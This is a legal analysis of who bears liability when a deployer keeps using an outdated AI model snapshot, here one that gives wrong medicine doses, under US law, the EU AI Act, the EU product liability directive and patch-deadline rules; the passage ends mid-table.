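A hosted provider can find every user of an old snapshot and stop supplying it within minutes, so the cost of tracing and replacing products is no longer much of an excuse. The concern in Modelski still applies if the duty arises each time a better model appears, but it mostly goes away if the duty arises only when the provider learns that the old model is dangerous.

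The argument about who should decide is harder to dismiss. In Ramirez v. Plough (1993), California's Supreme Court refused to hold a drug maker liable for failing to withdraw an over-the-counter medicine, because the FDA had decided that warnings were enough while research continued. No agency has made such a decision about the pharmacy's snapshot, so a court would have to work out without an expert judgement to defer to how shutting down the model would affect its other users.

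Those effects could be serious, because thousands of businesses may depend on the same snapshot and most may never ask it about medicines. A shutdown would protect the chain's customers but could cut off a clinic's translation service the same day. Kim's study suggests that many developers would notice the shutdown only after their software had failed. The chain would cope better, since it could send questions to pharmacists.

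The provider can usually avoid a full shutdown by filtering dosage answers from that snapshot or sending those questions to the successor. A provider that could have done this on day 0 but did nothing until day 40 would have trouble showing that it took reasonable care, whatever the law says about recalls. A shutdown makes sense when the danger is grave and the provider cannot isolate it, for example if the model gives harmful instructions across many subjects.

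Section 11 could matter once the provider starts to withdraw the snapshot. If the provider announces that the doses are the reason, the withdrawal looks like a voluntary recall, which it must carry out with reasonable care. It could fail to do so by giving its largest customers three more months on a model it has called dangerous, or by cutting off a hospital system overnight without telling anyone. Section 11 covers only injury and property damage, so a shop that lost a day's sales would have to rely on its contract.

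A routine retirement to save money probably does not count as a recall, so a provider might prefer to present a safety withdrawal as a routine retirement. Courts should discourage this by looking at what the provider knew rather than at the label it chose.

### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

If the chain had instead downloaded an open-weight model, the publisher could not have altered or deleted the chain's copy. Even if a government ordered a recall, section 11 would require only reasonable conduct, so a court could not blame the publisher for failing to do the impossible.

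But the publisher chose that arrangement. If a duty to repair falls only on companies that keep control of their models, a company can escape it by giving up control. Smith's suggestion that a product may be defective because its seller cannot update it would prevent this, but it would also make almost every open release defective from the start, however safe the model.

That goes too far, since courts do not treat a hammer as defective because its maker cannot change it later. Publishing the weights also protects the deployer, because no provider can then retire a model used in a medical system that took a year to approve. The deployer gains power over safety too, because it can retrain the model, add a filter or stop using it. Epstein's argument is therefore much stronger for a model with published weights than for a hosted one.

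The choice to release a model that cannot be withdrawn is better considered when judging whether the release was careful. A publisher that cannot take a model back should test it more thoroughly beforehand. If ordinary testing would have revealed that the model doubles children's doses, the fact that nobody could withdraw it afterwards makes the release more careless. But the publisher should not be liable merely because it could not take the model back if no reasonable test would have revealed the fault.

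### The European Union's AI Act

Unlike American judge-made law, the EU's AI Act requires some companies to act without waiting for an order. Under Article 20, as adopted in 2024, providers of high-risk AI systems must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system, as appropriate, if they have reason to think it does not meet the Act's requirements. They must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Under the Act, a withdrawal keeps a system still in the supply chain off the market, while a recall brings back or disables one that deployers already have.

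The duty may fall on the pharmacy chain rather than the company that made the model, because the Act treats whoever puts an AI system into service under its own name as that system's provider. The assistant is probably high-risk only if it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, and EU medical-device law already requires the maker of such a device to correct, withdraw or recall it if it does not comply.

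Article 20 does not yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it along with the other high-risk rules. This amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III now start on December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The original date was August 2, 2026. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the start moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements for such products where other EU law protects people equally well.

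The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's powers over the models themselves since August 2, 2026. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it may, where necessary and appropriate, ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, though it says it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available.

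A wrong dose at one pharmacy chain would probably not lead the Commission to use these powers, since the power to demand mitigation concerns risks at the level of the whole Union. It is also unclear what recalling a model would involve, because the Act as adopted defines recall for AI systems but not for models. Switching off a hosted snapshot would presumably be enough. If the weights had been published, the provider could remove the official download on request, but copies would remain.

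The 2026 amendment gives some idea of how European law may treat open releases. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, and AKOS says the ban takes effect on December 2, 2026. A provider whose system was not meant for this can still break the ban if the misuse was foreseeable and the system lacks adequate safeguards against it. The European Union's explanatory text requires providers to act when people get around the safeguards, but only in ways that are reasonable given how they released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. So a provider that has given up control has less to do after release, but it must still build in reasonable safeguards beforehand. The text covers only this ban, though the same approach would suit dosage faults.

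California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to build in the ability to shut them down completely and, when shutting one down, to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The shutdown requirement covered only models and modified versions that the developer still controlled, so it would not have applied to weights that other people had already downloaded.

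## Who controls the update under European product liability law

The AI Act lets regulators act against a dangerous model, but it does not compensate the people the model has hurt. In the European Union, compensation falls mainly under product liability law, which the EU has rewritten with software updates in mind. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Member states must turn it into national law.

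Liability under the new rules is strict. Only individuals can claim, and they can do so for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The pharmacy's injured customer could therefore claim, but the chain could not recover its lost sales.

The directive's articles are binding. Courts use the numbered recitals before them as a guide to what the articles are for, but a recital cannot override an article. Some of the most important statements about updates appear only in the recitals.

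### Software, AI and advice

Article 4 lists software as a product, while American courts are still arguing over whether it is one. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A hosted model snapshot is therefore a product, and so is an app built on it.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A model that a university publishes for research would normally be exempt. Weights that a company gives away to attract customers to its paid services are harder to classify, because free supply can still be commercial. A business that builds exempt software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

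Recital 13 also excludes information, giving e-books and media files as examples, and this could defeat the pharmacy customer's claim. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

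Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, thinks the same applies to chatbots. In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), an opinion for the German parliament's legal affairs committee, he wrote that product liability does not cover grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot, even if it damages someone's health. The pharmacy's customer would then have to rely on national negligence or contract law.

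There are good reasons to doubt this. The recital's examples are fixed content that a person wrote, whereas software produces a dosage answer each time it runs and can, in the same recital's words, cause damage "through its execution". Wagner's main argument is that the idea of a defect cannot balance freedom of information against privacy and reputation. That is persuasive for a chatbot that defames someone, but a wrong dose raises no question of privacy or reputation. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, also accepted that a car maker may be liable if its navigation system displays the wrong speed limit and this causes an accident. A customer who trusts a wrong dose is likewise relying on a number on a screen.

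The Court of Justice will have to decide whether a dosage answer counts as part of the product. The rest of this section assumes that it does. If the Court disagrees, the rules below still apply to AI that acts without giving advice, such as software that sets an insulin pump.

### What control means

Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control over a product if it supplies updates or other components, modifies the product, or consents to someone else doing so. The definition also lists the ability to supply updates, but the English text does not put "and" or "or" between these two parts. The German government's bill implementing the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), uses "or". Recital 19 supports that reading, since it treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates.

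A provider that hosts a model therefore controls each snapshot until retiring it. The publisher of an open-weight model may also have control in this legal sense, since it can still post a corrected version, even though it cannot change the copies that others hold.

Under the new directive, the date a court uses to judge a product's safety depends on the manufacturer's control. The 1985 directive has the court ask how safe people could expect the product to be when it entered the market. Article 7 of the new directive changes that date to when the product left the manufacturer's control. It sets no date for a product still under that control when it injures someone, but a court would presumably use the day of the injury. In that case, the pharmacy's provider could not argue that its snapshot was as good as any other model when the snapshot was released.

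The same shift narrows the "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the best available knowledge. If the product stays under the manufacturer's control, the defect must now have been undiscoverable throughout the period of control. The defence would not help the pharmacy's provider, which knew about the doses by day 0. It would be weak even before then, because anyone could have found the fault by asking the model about doses. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which the defence succeeded in Germany.

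### A better version does not make the old one defective

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one, including an update, exists. Recital 35 adds that supplying an update does not in itself show that the previous version was defective. A provider can therefore release a stronger model every month without making the older ones defective for that reason alone. An American court reached a similar result for escalator brakes in Lynch v. McStome.

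The rule protects a provider much better when it releases an upgrade than when it releases a safety update. If the provider announces that the new snapshot corrects dangerous doses, the customer can argue that the old snapshot is defective because of those doses, not only because a newer one exists. A court must also take into account any recall or other safety measure by the manufacturer, which probably includes a safety update. Under recital 34, however, such a measure does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

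This gives providers a reason to describe safety fixes as general improvements, but the directive's rules on evidence make that less useful. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its dosage tests and its records of which snapshot answered the customer. If the provider does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the provider proves otherwise.

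The customer does not have to explain how the model works. If a defect is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, showing that the product is likely defective can be enough. Under recital 30, a court can also treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All customers of a snapshot use the same weights, so one successful claim over its doses could make the next much easier.

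### When the danger came later

Article 11(1)(c) gives the manufacturer a defence if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product entered the market. The defence is reasonable for a bicycle maker whose customer let the brakes rust, but it would be too generous to a company that can still change its product remotely. Article 11(2) therefore removes the defence where the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, including "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety".

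Recital 51 limits this exception. The manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if supplying or installing it is beyond the manufacturer's control, for example when the owner does not install an update that the manufacturer supplied. The recital also states that the directive creates no obligation to provide updates.

Recital 51 only qualifies the exception to the defence for dangers that arose after the product's release, so it is not a general rule that whoever ignores an update bears the loss. If the danger was there from the start, the manufacturer never had that defence, and an ignored update does not create it. Recital 55 supports this reading, because it treats an injured person's failure to install an update as a reason to reduce damages. If supplying the update always cleared the manufacturer, there would be no damages to reduce.

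Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse damages if the injured person was also at fault, but it may not reduce them because a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage.

Together these rules give four results:

| Who ignored the update | Danger present from the start | Danger arose later, and the manufacturer supplied a fix |
|---|---|---|
| The injured person | Manufacturer liable, but the court may reduce or refuse damages | Manufacturer probably not liable |
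| Someone else | Manufacturer liable in full | Manufacturer probably not liable, so the victim has to pursue whoever ignored the fix |

The middle column follows from the articles. The right-hand column depends on recital 51, so it is less certain.

In the pharmacy example, the doubled children's doses come from the snapshot's weights, so the error was present at release and the provider falls in the middle column. The right-hand column would apply if regulators halved a medicine's maximum dose after release, or if attackers found a new way to manipulate the model.

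### An update ignored at home

Suppose a fault in a smart heater's original software sometimes stops it from switching off. The manufacturer sends an update with a clear warning, but the owner dismisses it every evening for a month, and then the heater burns her hand. The manufacturer is liable, but the court may reduce her damages or refuse them altogether. Recital 55 gives almost the same example. National courts decide how large any reduction is.

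The owner must have been negligent, so an owner who never saw the notice should not lose any compensation. A visitor burned by the heater keeps a full claim even if the owner was careless. Article 13 also counts the fault of anyone for whom the injured person is responsible, so an injured mother may recover less if her young son dismissed the notice. If the son is injured after his mother dismissed it, he keeps his full claim.

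For property damage, the German bill also counts the fault of whoever had the damaged item at the time. If a heater damages a sofa on loan to a neighbour, the sofa's owner could then recover less because the neighbour ignored the heater's update. This may not fit Article 13, since the neighbour looks like a third party.

The owner may also have a contract claim against whoever sold her the product. Under Article 8 of the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, a business that supplies software to a consumer must tell the consumer about the updates needed to keep it in line with the contract, including security updates, and must supply them. If the consumer does not install an update within a reasonable time, the supplier is not liable for a fault that results solely from the missing update. This protection applies only if the supplier told the consumer about the update and the consequences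 of not installing it, and if bad installation instructions did not cause the consumer's failure to install it. A sister directive on the sale of goods has a matching rule for devices with built-in software, such as the heater.

These rules determine whether the consumer got what she paid for, while the product liability directive covers compensation for injuries. Still, a court could sensibly apply the same two conditions when deciding whether she was negligent. A notice reading only "Version 4.2 is available" does not explain what may happen if she does not install the update.

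The rule on late installation does not help the pharmacy chain. It covers only contracts with consumers, so it does not excuse the chain's delay towards the provider. The chain also cannot use the rule against its own customers, because they have nothing to install.

### An update ignored at the pharmacy

The chain counts as the manufacturer of its assistant, because Article 4 defines a manufacturer to include anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on it. It is liable for defects in the components it built in, including the model. It cannot blame the customer for the missing update, since only the chain could update the model. It could still argue that the customer was negligent in ignoring the label on the packet.

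The provider cannot use the chain's 90-day delay to reduce what it owes the customer. Recital 55 describes third parties as people other than potentially liable businesses, so the chain may not be a third party, but this makes no difference to the customer. If the chain is itself liable as a manufacturer, Article 12 makes it and the provider jointly and severally liable. Otherwise, Article 13 applies and the provider's liability is not reduced. This follows from the text as long as the dosage answer is part of a product and the fault was there from the start.

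A clear warning on day 0 would not protect the provider from this claim either, because under recital 31 warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under section 10 of the American Restatement, by contrast, the whole claim is that the seller failed to warn. In Europe, the warning would matter mainly in the provider's dispute with the chain over who finally pays.

Article 15 prevents any contract from limiting or excluding liability towards the injured person. The provider therefore cannot rely on its terms against the customer, even if the chain accepted a term stating that businesses use a deprecated model at their own risk. For the same reason, the chain cannot avoid liability through its own notice that its assistant "does not give medical advice", although a court can consider the notice when deciding how much safety people could expect.

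If the provider is based outside the EU, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, the customer can also sue whoever imported the product into the EU or the provider's authorised representative there.

### Could the provider have switched it off?

Suppose the danger came later, as with the halved maximum dose. The provider supplies a corrected snapshot, but the chain does not switch to it. The provider would argue, citing recital 51, that installing the update was beyond its control because only the chain could change the model name in its own software.

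The customer has a strong counterargument that installation was always within the provider's control and the provider chose not to use that control. The owner in recital 51 has the product at home, where the manufacturer cannot reach it. The chain has no copy of the snapshot, and the provider runs it for every request. The provider could have retired the snapshot, filtered its dosage answers or, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, sent the requests to the successor.

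The provider could answer that this would make the owner's refusal in recital 51 meaningless for any hosted product. It could also argue that switching early would have broken its promise to give customers a notice period. The second argument is weak, because the provider wrote the promise itself, and OpenAI's policy already allows a shorter period where safety requires it. The first is stronger, and a court might accept it if the provider could remove the danger only by shutting down the snapshot for thousands of businesses, but not if a filter on one kind of answer would have been enough.

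All of this is inference, because no court has interpreted recital 51 and the directive does not mention hosted models that customers can pin. I expect the customer to have the better case, since the recital protects manufacturers that cannot act.

### The provider as maker of a component

The directive defines a component broadly enough to include a hosted model inside the chain's assistant. Under Article 8, if a defective component makes the finished product defective, the manufacturers of both are liable. The customer can therefore sue both companies.

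Article 11(1)(f) exempts a component maker from liability if it proves that the finished product's defect comes from that product's design, or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. The provider could argue that keeping an old snapshot was one of the chain's design decisions, and might even argue that each request naming the old snapshot was an instruction.

Neither argument seems likely to succeed for the doubled doses, because they came from weights that the provider had trained and was still selling access to on day 40. The defence fits a supplier that made a sound part for a badly designed machine, or built a bad part to the customer's drawings. Requesting one of several snapshots on sale is not much like giving the supplier a design to follow.

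The defence would be stronger if the chain had caused the error. Suppose the chain had instructed the model, in its system prompt, always to give a single figure and never to ask the patient's age. The model might then give an adult's dose for a child, when it would normally have asked for the age first. That defect would come from the assistant's design, so the provider would have a good chance of escaping liability. The text provides for this defence and requires the provider to prove it, but whether pinning is part of a product's design is an open question.

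### Wagner's account and its weak points

Wagner reads the whole directive as applying one principle, that liability follows control. Digital technology moves control from users to manufacturers, as when the driver of a self-driving car becomes a passenger. The manufacturer then chooses how safe the product will be, and Wagner argues that it will choose well only if it bears the full cost of accidents. On this principle, the provider should bear most of the loss in the pharmacy case, though the chain also had some control.

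Wagner also argues that Article 11(2)(c) creates an implied duty to supply updates, and calls the contrary sentence in recital 51 a "mystery". A company that must pay when it fails to update has, in practice, a duty to update. Wagner accepts that consumers can use the directive only to claim damages, not to demand an update.

Article 11(2)(c) takes away a defence but stops short of requiring manufacturers to supply updates. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective, and the manufacturer can also avoid liability without an update, for instance by withdrawing the product or filtering its answers. The manufacturer has a duty to pay for certain injuries, and an update is one way to prevent them. The EU put the duty to supply security updates in a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, and Recital 31 of that Act describes the two laws as complementary. That division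 would make little sense if Article 11 already contained the duty.

Wagner's principle also has the same weakness as a duty to repair that binds only companies that keep control, because a manufacturer can limit its liability by giving up control. If a manufacturer cannot update a device, a court judges the device by its safety on the day of sale, and the manufacturer keeps its defence for dangers that arise later. The directive defines control as the ability to supply updates, whether or not the company uses that ability, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

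The directive also does not require manufacturers to monitor products in use, collect complaints or warn customers about new dangers, as Wagner points out. Those duties come from product safety law and national negligence law, and the directive leaves negligence claims in place. A customer who cannot prove a defect could still argue that the provider was careless in leaving the old snapshot running.

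### Snapshots released before December 9, 2026

Products that entered the market before December 9, 2026 remain under the 1985 directive, not the new one. As first published, the new directive covered products launched "after 9 December" and the old one covered products launched before that date, so neither covered a product launched on December 9. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed the wording to "after 8 December", and the European Union published the correction in May 2026.

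Almost every snapshot that a deployer might pin today is therefore older than the new rules, including Claude Fable 5.2, which will run until at least November 2027. If the snapshot as a whole is the product, the 1985 directive will govern it throughout its life, even for a pharmacy that first uses it next summer. But EU product law usually counts each physical unit separately, so a car built in 2027 to a 2025 design is a 2027 product. Hosted software has no units, and although a court might treat each new customer's access as a separate supply, the text does not settle this.

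The difference matters because the old directive gives less protection to people harmed by software. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers software. Its test is whether a product was safe at launch, and it gives victims no right to the manufacturer's evidence. A company that stays on an old snapshot may therefore remain under the older, milder law, which discourages updating.

An update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new rules, because recital 40 treats the modified product as supplied on the date of the update. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, Article 4 sets two conditions for a substantial modification. The update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the risk.

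A fix that only makes the doses safer does not meet the second requirement, so it does not restart the ten-year period after which claims under the directive expire. Recital 58 confirms this for ordinary updates. The rule is sensible because a manufacturer should not face longer liability for repairing its product. A new model that corrects the doses but misses more of the dangerous combinations of medicines could meet both requirements. The chain could make that less likely by covering changes of model in its first risk assessment, much as an American device maker does in its change control plan.

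A substantial update after December 9 restarts the ten-year period under Article 17. The modified product should also fall under the new directive, since recital 39 describes it as a new product. This is a strong inference, but no article states it directly.

### National laws

Member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass laws implementing the directive, and several will probably miss the date. The *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), by the central and eastern European law firm Wolf Theiss, reports that Croatia adopted its law in June. Austria published a draft only on October 23 and had not sent a bill to parliament. Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament by November 27, but it is meant to apply to products launched from December 9 even if it passes later.

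Germany's government sent its bill to parliament in February. Germany was still among eight countries at the bill stage in August, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). Northern Ireland must also implement the directive by December 9, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the 1985 directive.

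A country's delay in enacting the directive matters to victims, because one private party normally cannot sue another under a directive until it becomes national law. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may not be able to interpret a 1980s definition of "product" to include a hosted model.

Member states may not set a different level of protection unless the directive allows it, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that national drafts differ on the development risk defence, damages for non-material harm and the disclosure of evidence. None of these differences changes who bears the risk of an ignored update, but those over disclosure could decide whether a customer can prove which snapshot gave the wrong dose.

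## When a deployer must install a fix

European product liability law can make the pharmacy chain pay without proof that it was careless. In a negligence claim, the customer would have to show that the chain waited too long. For some software, aircraft and rental cars, a law or an industry standard sets a time limit for installing fixes. No such rule covers the chain's snapshot, so a court would have to weigh the danger of waiting against the burden of acting sooner.

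### Six rules with deadlines

Four of the rules below concern security flaws, which are weaknesses an attacker could use to break into a system. The rules for aircraft and rental cars cover any fault that makes the aircraft or car unsafe.

| Rule and who must follow it | Trigger | Deadline | Accepted alternative | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA directive BOD 26-04: US federal civilian agencies | A known security flaw in an agency's system | 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next major upgrade | Reducing the danger, for example by taking the system off the internet, can extend the deadline | No fine |
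| Grid standard CIP-007-6: operators of important North American power systems | A new security patch | Review patches at least every 35 days, then act within 35 days | A dated plan for reducing the danger | In the US, up to about $1.58 million per violation per day |
| Payment card standard: businesses that handle card data | A patch for a critical flaw | One month from release | A documented substitute safeguard | Penalties under contracts with banks and card companies |
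| Cyber Essentials: UK organisations that want the certificate | A fix for a high-risk or critical flaw | 14 days from release | Another fix approved by the vendor, such as a changed setting | Automatic failure |
| FAA airworthiness directives: anyone operating the aircraft | The FAA finds an unsafe condition | Set in each directive, sometimes before the next flight | Another method that the FAA approves as safe enough | Civil penalties or loss of a licence |
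| US rental car law: companies with fleets of 35 or more | A safety recall notice | Stop renting the car within 24 hours, or 48 if the notice covers more than 5,000 of the company's vehicles | Temporary repair specified by the manufacturer, until the full one is available | Civil penalties of more than $25,000 per violation |

### How the security rules treat delay

The previous directive gave agencies 14 days to fix most flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, regardless of how much damage each could do, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) from the security company Tenable. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on June 10, replaces that rule with four questions: whether the system is open to the public internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them total or only partial control. CISA publishes the answers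 to the last three, so an agency only has to determine whether its own system is exposed.

If every answer points to the greatest danger, the agency has three days to install the fix and must also check whether attackers have already broken in. If none does, it can wait for the next major upgrade. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists all 16 combinations. For example, if attackers are using automated tools to exploit a flaw that gives them partial control, the agency has three days if the system is publicly exposed and 14 if it is not. An agency can gain time by taking the system off the internet, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* points out. When CISA tried the method at one large agency, 1% of the flaws needed fixing in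 three days, and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade.

Agencies must start meeting these deadlines by December 7, 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. CISA was already setting very short deadlines in the autumn. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on Tuesday, October 27, that CISA had given federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

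Enforcement is weak. The old directive made agencies report their progress but did not penalise those that were late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In September 2026, an inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the power to make agencies comply with its directives. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed a June 2025 deadline for securing their cloud software, and 78 still had not complied the following February. The cloud directive concerned settings, which are often easier to change than software. Cloud companies that sell to agencies face a stronger penalty, because FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any that are not following its corresponding rules after March 7, 2027.

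The grid standard gives operators the most freedom not to install a patch. *CIP-007-6*, from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, allows up to 70 days between a patch's release and any action. NERC accepts that patching a running system can endanger the power supply more than the flaw does, and that operators may have to wait during threatening weather or high demand. An operator that does not install the patch must write down what it will do about the flaw instead, and by when. The deadline can be an event, such as the next planned outage of at least two days, and there is no maximum. Extending it, however, requires a senior manager's approval. A replacement standard takes effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The maximum fine in the table comes from a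 2025 notice in the Federal Register.

The payment card standard is a private rule that card companies enforce through contracts. For patches that are not critical, a business may assess the risk and set its own deadline, according to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.3.3*. A business that cannot meet a requirement for technical or business reasons may use a substitute safeguard, called a compensating control. But PCI SSC, which publishes the standard, says in *Can a compensating control be used* that a business cannot use one to excuse a deadline it has already missed. The same rule makes sense for AI, since a filter that the pharmacy chain adds on day 41 does not help the customer injured on day 40.

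Since April 2026, organisations that miss the 14-day limit for installing urgent fixes automatically fail Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed certificate, according to GRC Solutions' *The Cyber Essentials Scheme's 2026 Update*. A changed setting can count as a fix if the vendor publishes it as one, according to the IT company Claranet (2026). The scheme also treats a fix as urgent if the vendor does not say how serious the flaw is. A similar rule for AI models would give deployers a reason to demand clear release notes, because they would have to install an update with a vague note by the deadline for urgent fixes.

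### Aircraft and rental cars

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. Bell Helicopter's customers could keep their old rotor blades because the FAA dropped its plan to issue a directive. Once a directive applies, each flight that breaches it is a separate violation. In 2008 the FAA proposed fining Southwest Airlines $10.2 million for flying 46 aircraft without the required inspections for cracks, including some flights after the airline had noticed the lapse. Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

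A mandatory fix can be a return to an older version. In late 2025, after passengers were hurt when a JetBlue Airbus suddenly lost altitude, European and American regulators ordered airlines to correct the flight-control software on A320-family aircraft before flying them again. On most of the affected planes, airlines did this by going back to the previous version. OpenAI also fixed GPT-4o by rolling it back to an earlier version.

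The rental car law grew out of the deaths of two sisters, Raechel and Jacqueline Houck, in California in 2004. Enterprise had rented them an unrepaired Chrysler PT Cruiser that was under recall for a power steering leak that could cause a fire. The car caught fire and crashed. Enterprise eventually admitted negligence, and in 2010 a jury awarded the sisters' parents $15 million. Congress passed the Raechel and Jacqueline Houck Safe Rental Car Act in 2015, and it took effect in June 2016.

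The law gives rental companies a day or two to stop renting the car, then as long as they need to repair it. This approach is useful for AI because a deployer needs time to test a new model but can quickly withdraw the old one from a dangerous task. The pharmacy chain could stop its assistant from answering dosage questions on day 0, then spend 60 days testing the successor without endangering anyone.

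### Those who expose others must fix first

No federal law requires private owners to get a recalled car repaired. An owner can ignore the recall letter for years, but a rental company would have to take the same car out of its fleet within a day. The difference makes sense if the law puts the duty on whoever exposes other people to a danger those people cannot see. A rental company receives the recall notices, and its customers cannot practically check for them at the counter. The company also has other cars to offer, while a private owner may need the household's only car to get to work.

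The principle does not explain everything in the law. A private owner's failing brakes also endanger passengers and pedestrians, who have no more warning than a renter. Federal law stops dealers from delivering new cars under recall, but it does not stop them from selling used cars that are. These gaps probably have more to do with politics and the difficulty of policing millions of owners than with who deserves protection. Private owners can still be liable in negligence if they ignore a known fault and hurt someone.

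On this principle, the pharmacy chain is like a rental company. It received the notice and chooses the version, and its customers cannot tell which version is answering them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop for personal use is closer to the private owner. The AI Act similarly excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity from its definition of a deployer.

### Which deadlines reach AI

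The security rules can cover the software around a model. In May 2025, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. The flaw let anyone who could reach an installation run code there without logging in. Deployers that run open-weight models need software of this kind, and those that are federal agencies must fix listed flaws in it by the deadline.

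A way to trick the model itself can also count as a security flaw. In June 2025 Microsoft published a vulnerability number for a weakness in its Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker extract a company's data with a specially written email. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

A wrong dose is different because there is no attacker. Suppose CISA listed the pharmacy's fault anyway and a federal clinic ran the same assistant. The assistant is open to the public, but nobody is exploiting the fault or automating attacks on it, and it does not give anyone total control. CISA's table would give the clinic 60 days to install the fix, but the pharmacy's customer took the overdose on day 40. The table measures danger from attackers, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a deployer should act when the model itself is dangerous.

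The rules for cars and aircraft do cover dangerous behaviour. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because its Full Self-Driving software could, for instance, go straight on from a turn-only lane. The fix was a software update sent to the cars. Rental companies with large enough fleets could not lawfully rent out an affected car until it had the update. A pharmacy has no such deadline for fixing an AI that gives wrong doses.

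### Following instructions under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty on deployers to install fixes. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures to use them according to their instructions, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe necessary maintenance, including software updates. A deployer therefore probably breaks the Act if it ignores an update that the instructions require. Neither article sets a deadline, so the duty depends heavily on how the instructions are worded. "Install safety updates within 14 days" creates a clear obligation, while "keep the system up to date" is open to dispute. It is also unclear whether an email sent a year after the sale becomes part of the instructions.

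Article 26 has a second duty that does not depend on an update. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health or safety, it must suspend use and tell both the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Much as under the rental car law, the deployer has to stop first and can repair later. A provider's warning about dosage answers would be a clear reason to suspend that use. Fines for breaking Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small businesses.

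These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them along with the Act's other high-risk rules. Once they apply, they still might not bind the pharmacy chain, because the Act would probably treat it as the assistant's provider. Article 26 would be more likely to bind the chain if it had bought a finished assistant from a health software company and used it under that company's name.

### Weighing a delay when there is no deadline

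In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), an American appeals court had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge in New York harbour with nobody aboard. The barge had broken loose and sunk. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L), and the burden of preventing it (B). A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution when B is less than P × L. English courts weigh much the same factors without writing them as a formula.

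Suppose the pharmacy's old snapshot causes a serious overdose about once every 33 days, and each overdose does €100,000 of harm. The daily probability is 0.03, so the expected harm is €3,000 a day. The chain could switch to the new snapshot immediately, but without testing it would risk regressions with an expected cost of €100,000. Testing takes 20 days and costs €15,000. A filter that blocks 80% of the dangerous answers costs €10,000. If testing finds every serious regression, the plans compare as follows:

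| Plan | Harm before the switch | Testing | Filter | Regressions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at once, untested | €0 | €0 | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
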